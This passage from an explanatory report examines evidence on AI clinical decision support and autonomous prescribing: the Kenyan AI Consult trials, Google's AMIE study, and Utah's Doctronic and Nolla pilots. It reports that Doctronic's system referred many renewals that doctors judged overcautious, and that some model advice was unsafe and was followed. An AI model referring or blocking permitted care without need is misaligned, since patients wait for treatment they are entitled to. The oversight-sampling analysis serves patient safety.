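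Each patient also had one of only seven conditions. A general clinic sees many more conditions, as well as patients with nothing seriously wrong, so it would have to test the threshold again on its own cases. The threshold also treats all errors alike, so a hospital might want a doctor to see every patient with chest pain, however consistent the model's answers were.

#### How a confident error escapes

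A consistent model keeps reaching the same answer from the same information, but that answer can be wrong if the information is wrong or incomplete.

Suppose the kidney patient arrives at a hospital that uses this system. A different clinic prescribed her tramadol, but the hospital's software failed to import the prescription, and she is too drowsy to list her medicines. The model diagnoses a urinary infection in all five runs, based on her age, her confusion and a slightly abnormal urine test. Because its consistency score is perfect, no doctor reviews the diagnosis, and she goes on taking the tramadol.

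Suppose the same fault affects other patients. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, the model would keep 494 of every 1,000 cases and get about five of them wrong. If the missing medicines made another 30 of those answers wrong, the model would make about 35 errors, and its accuracy on the cases it keeps would fall from 98.9% to 92.9%. It would still pass the same number of cases to doctors, who would see none of the errors because they would review only the other 506 patients.

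Raising the threshold will not help, since these cases already have the highest possible score. The hospital could instead have somebody check a random sample of the cases the model keeps. A sample of 25 has about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 35 errors, compared with about 23% when there were only five. But the reviewer needs better information than the model had. If she reads the same incomplete record, she may well diagnose a urinary infection too. To find the missing tramadol, she would have to call the pharmacy or ask the woman's daughter to bring in the tablets.

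## Results from working clinics

The largest tests of how a model's advice affects patients in working clinics come from Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus a supervised year and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the notes, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o, which replies with a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer can still keep the plan unchanged. This is co-pilot mode with the usual order reversed, since the clinician makes the plan and the model checks it.

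### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would still know it when later treating patients without the tool.

The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had the tool. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

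Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 assisted patients (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 control patients (2.0%), so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). For an event this rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, so the adjusted estimate of the risk of treatment failure was about a quarter lower with the tool.

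#### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 assisted patients and 401 control patients, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 assisted and 585 control patients. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse regardless of the tool's effect.

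An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Assisted patients | Failures | Control patients | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 100 | 1 (1%) | 600 | 9 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 1,100 | 31 (2.8%) | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) |

Assisted patients do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them attend the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

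Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this account, but their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics, so the support is weaker than it seems. Differences between officers may also have contributed. Each group had only about 100 failures, so one busy officer with many failures could noticeably raise a group's raw rate.

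The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit, because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The statement in the paper's abstract that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is too strong, since a modest reduction is quite possible.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller effect. The control group's rate was 2.0%, exactly what the sample size calculation assumed, although the researchers say that failures were rarer than they had anticipated and that this made the estimate less precise. Their assumption about the tool's effect was optimistic, because even very good advice would be unlikely to prevent half of all treatment failures.

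Officers from both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. Either problem could also have hidden a benefit by making the groups more alike.

#### Better notes

The panel also judged the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

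Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the tool prompts officers to record more and they could copy its suggestions into the notes. When the researchers looked at particular decisions, they found little difference between the groups. Officers handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of patients with a fever in the assisted group and 46% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers in the two groups also diagnosed and treated high blood pressure at similar rates. These comparisons involved fewer patients than the main one, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

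Average spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per assisted patient after adjustment. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, and it covers several types of medicine, so the result needs confirmation. The model cost 4 cents per patient to run, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### How clinicians handled serious alerts

This part of the trial shows how well clinicians supervise a model when real patients are waiting. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A diagram in the paper by Agweyu and colleagues shows what the officers did with each kind of advice.

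| Experts' rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

Officers rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (40%) and 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but they followed the other 25 unsafe recommendations at least in part. With so few unsafe cases, the true rejection rate for unsafe advice could be from about 27% to 56%. Some officers who partly followed unsafe advice may have left out the dangerous part, which would make their supervision better than it appears from these counts.

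Officers also rejected about 12 pieces of safe advice for every unsafe one. An officer who rejects an alert keeps the original plan, which may have been adequate, so this does not mean that they harmed 206 patients. The break-even formula does not apply directly because the model was commenting on someone else's plan, so there is no score for the model alone to compare with the result.

#### Were the officers' responses justified?

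The experts judged the officers' response to the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The officer had followed the advice in part in 487 of these cases, had not followed it in 214, and had followed it fully in only 15.

The experts' judgment of the advice may also have strongly influenced their judgment of the officer. They considered full compliance justified in 180 cases, the same number in which officers fully followed safe advice. They considered it unjustified in 15 cases, the same number in which officers fully followed neutral or unsafe advice. These matches could be a coincidence, since the diagram does not link individual cases, but they suggest that the experts expected officers to follow good advice completely.

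That may be too strict, because an officer who orders one of two recommended tests might know that the patient can't afford both. In a survey for an earlier study in the same clinics, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The 71.6% is good evidence that officers left much sound advice unused, but weaker evidence that they were wrong each time.

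#### The earlier version of the tool

In 2024, officers had to click a button to get the model's advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from that period. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. The officer's first draft had a safety problem in 547 records, and the model's advice led to a full or partial correction in only 118 of them (22%).

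The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Part of this difference can be explained by how they counted advice as followed. When they reviewed the most serious cases, they found that the model had often endorsed a wrong test or treatment the officer had already written down, so it had failed to catch the error but had not caused it. An officer who changed nothing after such advice appeared to have followed it, whereas helpful advice counted only if the officer changed the plan.

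Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as harm. One reviewer flagged 10 of the 37 cases rated as major concerns, and many of the 37 were matters of judgement. Follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

In the later trial, officers followed 78% of safe red alerts at least in part, so automatic alerts may have made good advice harder to overlook. They also followed 60% of unsafe alerts at least in part, close to the 58% in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured uptake differently and the trial's figures cover only red alerts, but it gives no sign that the new design made officers better at rejecting bad advice.

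### Fewer errors without clearly better outcomes

Between the 2024 version and the trial, Penda tested the automatic version on almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda randomly gave about half the officers in each clinic access to the tool, which balanced the groups across clinics better than in the later trial. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

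A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. As mentioned in the first section, their ratings showed 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

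In both studies, officers with the tool wrote better notes, but neither study showed a clear improvement in patients' health. Their findings are therefore more alike than their headline results, which look much more encouraging in the earlier study than in the trial. When called about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the earlier study's assisted group and 4.3% in its control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the call.

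Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which limits how much reducing errors can improve outcomes. Raters found fault with the treatment in about half of visits, but treatment failed in about 2% of the trial's patients. Even if these errors caused every treatment failure, reducing them by 13% would lower the failure rate only from about 2% to about 1.7%.

#### Coaching

Penda also worked hard to get officers to use the tool in the earlier study, by Korom and colleagues. In the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as officers in the control group, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the assisted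 group and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% after the coaching began. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during that first month. In the trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so their result is a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply switches such a tool on.

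The earlier study may also have improved the control group's performance in the trial. Officers with the tool learned to avoid triggering its warnings, and the share of their visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%. The study ended four days before the trial began in the same network, so some of the trial's control officers had probably just spent weeks learning from the tool.

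#### Problems with both measures

Ratings of notes can make a tool look better than it is. By the end of the earlier study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Raters have less reason to suspect an error when a note is fuller. They also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors.

Patients' later behaviour can make inappropriate prescribing look better than appropriate prescribing. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be more satisfied when they get one, even if they don't need it. Treatment failure in the trial included returning with unresolved symptoms, so an officer who correctly withheld a drug could have more recorded failures.

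Neither measure reflects the rare cases in which advice might have saved a life. Two patients in the earlier study died after the model had raised red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose officer was in the control group and could not see the alerts. The other was a baby with a fever and low oxygen, whose officer had the tool but may not have seen the advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues think the deaths were potentially preventable, but nobody can know whether the officers would have acted on the alerts in time.

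### How many patients a trial needs

Rare harm is the strongest reason to keep a clinician in charge, and the hardest outcome to measure. In the Kenyan trial, 17 control patients and 14 assisted patients died or went into hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. The independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

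Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial to study these events. Simulations suggested that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference, and they decided against it.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives similar answers. The estimates below are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They include the trial's allowance of 50% more patients, which is needed because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

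| Difference to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | about 7,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.74% (13% fewer) | about 130,000 |
| Hospital admission or death falls from 0.37% to 0.26% (30% fewer) | about 120,000 |
| Hospital admission or death rises from 0.37% to 0.47% (one more per 1,000) | about 200,000 |
| A serious event falls from 10% to 8.7% (13% fewer) in sicker patients | about 24,000 |

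A trial in sicker patients would need far fewer people because a larger share of them would have serious events. It would also provide more evidence about complex care than the Kenyan trial, in which only 1.5% of patients were over 55 and most had an infection or a fever. Advice for the invented 76-year-old woman on twelve medicines would be harder to get right, and good or bad advice would affect her more.

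### AMIE with real patients

Unlike the Kenyan model, Google's AMIE communicated directly with patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, between April and November 2025. AMIE collected details of their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received a transcript and a summary before the appointment.

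A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk that patients would harm themselves or others, serious distress caused by the chat, possible clinical harm, or a request from the patient. No physician had to stop a chat, but physicians stepped in with comments three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

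#### Diagnoses and plans

Ninety-eight of the patients attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors used the medical records to decide each patient's final diagnosis. It was AMIE's first choice in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and on its list in 90%. For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis was the treating clinician's best judgement. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions first, which may have raised its score.

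Other doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. AMIE had done better than doctors in the studies with actors. Here, though, the clinicians could examine the patient, read the full record and use AMIE's notes, while AMIE had only the chat. The researchers did not show AMIE's plans to patients or clinicians, so the plans had no effect on treatment.

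In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. This did little harm here because they saw the patients themselves, but it would matter much more in a clinic that relied on a doctor's later review to catch a model's mistakes.

#### What 100 chats can show about harm

With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for rare overrides. A clinic with 1,000 such chats a month could have as many as 30 that a supervisor should stop. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats in a row without a stop.

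The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women and people seeking help for their mental health. Nobody in the study needed emergency care, so it provides no evidence about whether AMIE would recognise a patient who did. Participants knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

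All the patients used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. Such a study can show that the arrangement is workable and that harm is not very common, but not whether AMIE made patients more or less safe. It also cannot show what would have happened without the supervising physicians, who were there to prevent the events the researchers were counting.

### Virtual urgent care

Online urgent care suits comparisons between a model and a clinician because both can work from the same conversation. Emanuel and Baker-Butler defend autonomous AI by citing a study of 461 online visits in which the software's recommendation was rated better more often than the doctor's. But according to Brodeur and colleagues, the software combined machine-learning classifiers with fixed rules and was not a language model. The researchers also rated the recommendations after the visits were over. The study is evidence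 that software can give good advice for common complaints, but it does not show how well a language model would do or whether patients would have recovered sooner if the software had made the decisions.

Brodeur and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Tao and colleagues in which a language model took patients' histories before they saw a specialist. Consultations became more efficient, and those involved thought care was better coordinated. A specialist still saw every patient, so this trial too tested a model assisting clinicians.

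None of these studies randomised patients between a model acting alone and the same model under a clinician's review. The Kenyan researchers compared clinicians with and without a model's advice, and the Boston researchers had no comparison group. The evidence on whether review makes patients safer therefore still comes from written cases, simulations and calculations.

A randomized trial could directly test the effect of removing clinician review. The model would write a plan for every patient, and researchers would randomly assign each plan to take effect immediately or wait for a clinician's approval. Recruiting enough patients would again be difficult. If about 0.37% of patients would die or be hospitalized with or without review, researchers would need roughly 115,000 people to show that removing it adds no more than one such event per 1,000.

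## Autonomous prescribing in Utah and the rules on who may decide

In January 2026, Utah began letting residents renew prescriptions by chatting with an AI system made by Doctronic. At first, a doctor approves every renewal. If the system does well, doctors will check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually only a sample. The pilot would then remove prior review for real patients, but without the random assignment that would show what difference the reviewer made.

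Utah law would normally forbid autonomous prescribing. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a company and its regulator to suspend particular rules for a limited time, so that the state can learn whether the rules need changing. Doctronic's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

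### What the system may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

The invented 76-year-old woman with kidney disease could not renew her tramadol this way because it is a controlled drug, or her perindopril because it is not on the list. She could ask to renew her aspirin and metoclopramide.

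For the metoclopramide, she would prove her identity and send a photo of the label. The system would check the name and look her up in Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it found a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor would take over. Otherwise, the system would ask why she takes the drug and how well it works. It would also ask about side effects, allergies, her other medicines and recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests her treatment requires.

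The system must refer a case to a doctor if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the medicine may be causing a problem. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can send any renewal back to a doctor.

This woman's dose is too high for her kidneys, so she should be one of the patients referred. Her referral may depend on her mentioning her kidney disease, because a dispensing record lists drugs, not test results.

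### How review is meant to shrink

The 2025 agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase one is co-pilot mode (level A2 on the scale in the first section), and the later phases are autonomous mode (level A3). Doctors would review some renewals in every phase, but in phase three they would review at most 10% of those the system approved.

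If the system approves 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are unsafe, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. A patient with a 30-day supply may also finish it before the monthly review.

Under the original plan, doctors might have reviewed only one renewal of a particular drug, or none, before phase two, because the 250 patients were spread across 192 drugs. The state has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced. Even if a group's 250 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true rate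 of serious errors could still be about 1.2%.

Accounts of phase two also differ. The agreement calls for review of every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its initial term ended in October 2026. The state can extend it, but the office's published answers do not show whether it has, or whether any group of medicines has reached phase two.

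### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The figures below convert the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* to counts per 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the referral overcautious) |

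Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This account suggests that only disputed renewals went to a second doctor. If so, the second review could only raise the agreement rate, even though a second doctor might have objected to some renewals that the first approved.

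Utah officials reported in slides for the state licensing board that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the reviewers were judging the information the system had gathered. If neither the reviewer nor the system knew about a patient's kidney disease, they could agree on a wrong dose. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

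About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. As in the AMIE study with real patients, doctors supervised every case, so the absence of incidents doesn't show how safe the system would be acting alone. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse it. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

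Another figure often quoted for Doctronic is a 99.2% match between its treatment plans and doctors' plans. Medical Economics (2026) reports that this figure came from 500 urgent care cases, so it does not measure how well the system renews long-term medicines.

The state and the company seem to differ about the overcautious referrals. The office welcomed the caution and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce it, while Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This change would help patients who now wait unnecessarily for a doctor, but the 91% figure would no longer apply, because the system would be approving cases it used to refer.

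### The licensing board asks for a halt

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) places the letter in March. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

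The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. They also complained that the board members had acted outside a public meeting.

This answers the concern about patients using the system in April, but not what happens once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, for which the state relies on the results of phase one. Perrone reports that the programme's five-member oversight board consists of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state has since set up a working group with the licensing board, which now reviews new proposals.

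Doctronic responds that it chose the drugs conservatively and that its system checks for interactions at every renewal. Oskowitz has argued that, within narrow limits, the system can be more thorough than a rushed visit. This is plausible, since software can ask every question every time, but the figures published so far compare its decisions with doctors' opinions of them, not with the care patients would otherwise have received.

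### Why renewal is narrower than starting a drug

To start a drug, a prescriber has to diagnose the problem, decide whether to treat it, choose a drug and set a dose. At renewal, a clinician has already made those choices, and the patient has some experience of taking the drug. Doctronic's system can only continue the prescription unchanged or refer the patient. Because it can refer uncertain cases, renewal is much safer to automate than writing a regimen.

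The earlier decision to prescribe the drug may no longer be right, though. The patient's kidney function may have declined, a hospital may have stopped the drug, or another doctor may have added one that interacts with it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued this in a letter to the state. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) gave the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The software can't take the patient's blood pressure before renewing it, but a pharmacist can.

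The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes much of this in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full medical record. The memorandum lists what a dispensing record can miss, including kidney function, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. It also concludes that this information matters most in long-term care, the pilot's main purpose.

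The office nevertheless decided against a strict requirement. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they refuse. One argument was that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Clinicians approve many from a queue without much review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Another argument concerned access. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug that works.

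These are good reasons to compare the system with actual care rather than an ideal doctor. But a pharmacist's emergency refill fills a gap and usually lasts 30 days, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90. The pharmacist may also know the patient.

The office's third argument is weaker. The office says the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, but the list includes metformin, statins and levothyroxine, and the memorandum itself names kidney, liver and thyroid tests as useful information that a full record might add.

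The office proposed extra checks for some riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all increase the risk of bleeding, the system would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and would send the request to a doctor if the patient answered "yes" to any of them. The first supply would last 30 days, and a doctor would reassess the patient's kidneys at about 90 days. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, Doctronic would need a recent blood test on file. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since removed it and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

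Rules like these make the model's task easier because people, rather than the model, anticipate the complications. They work only for dangers that someone thought of, and only if the patient answers accurately.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah authorised an AI system to start treatment as well. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla Health will prescribe for acne. The system may diagnose mild to moderate acne in adults and choose creams or gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe tablets, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or who have severe acne.

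In the current first stage, two independent Utah doctors must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Nolla can apply to move to weekly review after the fact once doctors and the system agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the system has missed none of its mandatory stops. This pilot too is meant to become autonomous, and in the last stage doctors would check at least 10% of cases each month.

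Doctronic's 2025 agreement lists how often its system agrees with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a figure. If Nolla's 95% threshold applied, Doctronic would fail if only the first doctor's verdict counted (91%) and pass if either doctor's approval was enough (97%). Regulators need to specify how they will count disagreements before they see the results.

The acne system has more to decide than Doctronic's, but its mistakes will usually do less harm. The wrong cream may irritate a healthy 25-year-old's skin, while renewing an anticoagulant for someone with a slow internal bleed could kill them.

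Utah has approved three other clinical pilots. August AI handles refills, Expect Fitness offers physical therapy exercises, and Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce defends the Legion Health pilot by pointing to shortages that leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care.

### Who may prescribe

American state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah can suspend enforcement of its own rules, but it can't waive federal law. Federal law has not stopped the pilot so far because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The company is relying on that position, which a later administration could reverse.

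H.R. 238, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah's agreements provide something like the required state authorisation but do not meet the FDA requirement.

#### The FDA's rules on decision support

A 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently rather than rely mainly on the software. It must not analyse medical images or signals. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would now tolerate software that gives only one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate.

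The exemption is therefore designed for software that a professional reviews. A tool that advises a pharmacist about a dose may qualify, but a system that renews the prescription itself acts without a professional first reviewing its reasons. Software outside the exemption can still be legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and demand evidence that it is safe and effective.

The exemption also requires that the professional be able to check the advice, whether or not she does. The dermatology doctors who accepted wrong answers because a citation seemed to support them could have checked those answers.

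#### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

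The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. Article 14 alone would therefore not rule out something like Utah's later phases, although national laws on prescribing might.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

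### Licensing the software

In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing scheme for autonomous clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether doctors will remain part of the best care, so people on both sides of that argument appear to see a need for licensing.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework. He argues, according to TechTarget, that medicine standardised doctors' training and testing to protect patients from unproven practitioners, and that software doing a clinician's work needs common standards too. He told Perrone that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human. The state rejects that description because each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the state can end it at any time.

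A common standard would have advantages over separate agreements because it would prevent companies from negotiating different benchmarks for similar work and let hospitals compare products that had passed the same test.

One objection to licensing a model like a doctor is that a company can replace the model behind its product overnight, whereas a doctor's knowledge changes gradually after qualifying. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. To prevent this, a licence would have to cover a specific version and task, and the licensing body would need to decide which updates require a new test.

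It is also unclear what test a model should have to pass, since exam scores poorly predict how it will handle a real consultation. Doctors pass exams but also spend years treating patients under supervision. Utah's phases are a rough equivalent of that supervised practice for software, but they take longer than an exam and cover only a few tasks.

Suspending a licence penalises a doctor by threatening their livelihood. A program has no livelihood to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the company, through fines, withdrawal of the product or liability for injuries.

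Some doctors' organisations object to reducing physician oversight. The American College of Physicians (2026), for example, wrote to Utah's licensing board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and preserve that oversight. A licence could satisfy critics whose main complaint is the lack of independent evidence, but not those who think a doctor should make every such decision.

### Who is liable

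In malpractice cases, American courts generally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have and, if not, whether that injured the patient. A model's advice is one of the circumstances they consider, but it does not excuse a careless decision.

Suppose a doctor approves the kidney patient's full dose of metoclopramide because a model passed it, and the patient develops the involuntary movements the drug can cause. She can sue the doctor for missing something a careful doctor would have checked. She can also sue the developer, who will probably reply that the software only gave advice and the doctor made the decision.

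A doctor who dismisses a model's warning about a dose is not automatically negligent, because a careful doctor may have good reason to disagree. But the software will have logged the warning, so the patient's lawyer can show that it appeared on the screen. Ignoring a correct warning may become harder to defend as models improve and more clinics use them.

Fear of liability can therefore lead a reviewer to accept more of the software's advice, including wrong advice, if she expects blame for overriding it. If she instead expects blame for relying on it, she will reject more of its advice, including some that would have helped.

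When no clinician was consulted, an injured patient's claim shifts towards the company that ran the system and the clinic that chose it. A revised EU product liability directive makes such claims easier for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defect does not have to prove that the maker was negligent.

Utah has tried to keep companies from avoiding liability. Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Nolla's contract with the office, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bans such disclaimers from the start. Companies must also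 carry insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. Mello still found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

#### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription in these pilots goes out under a human doctor's licence. In phase one, that makes sense, because a doctor has approved it. In the later phases, the named doctor may know nothing about the patient until something has gone wrong.

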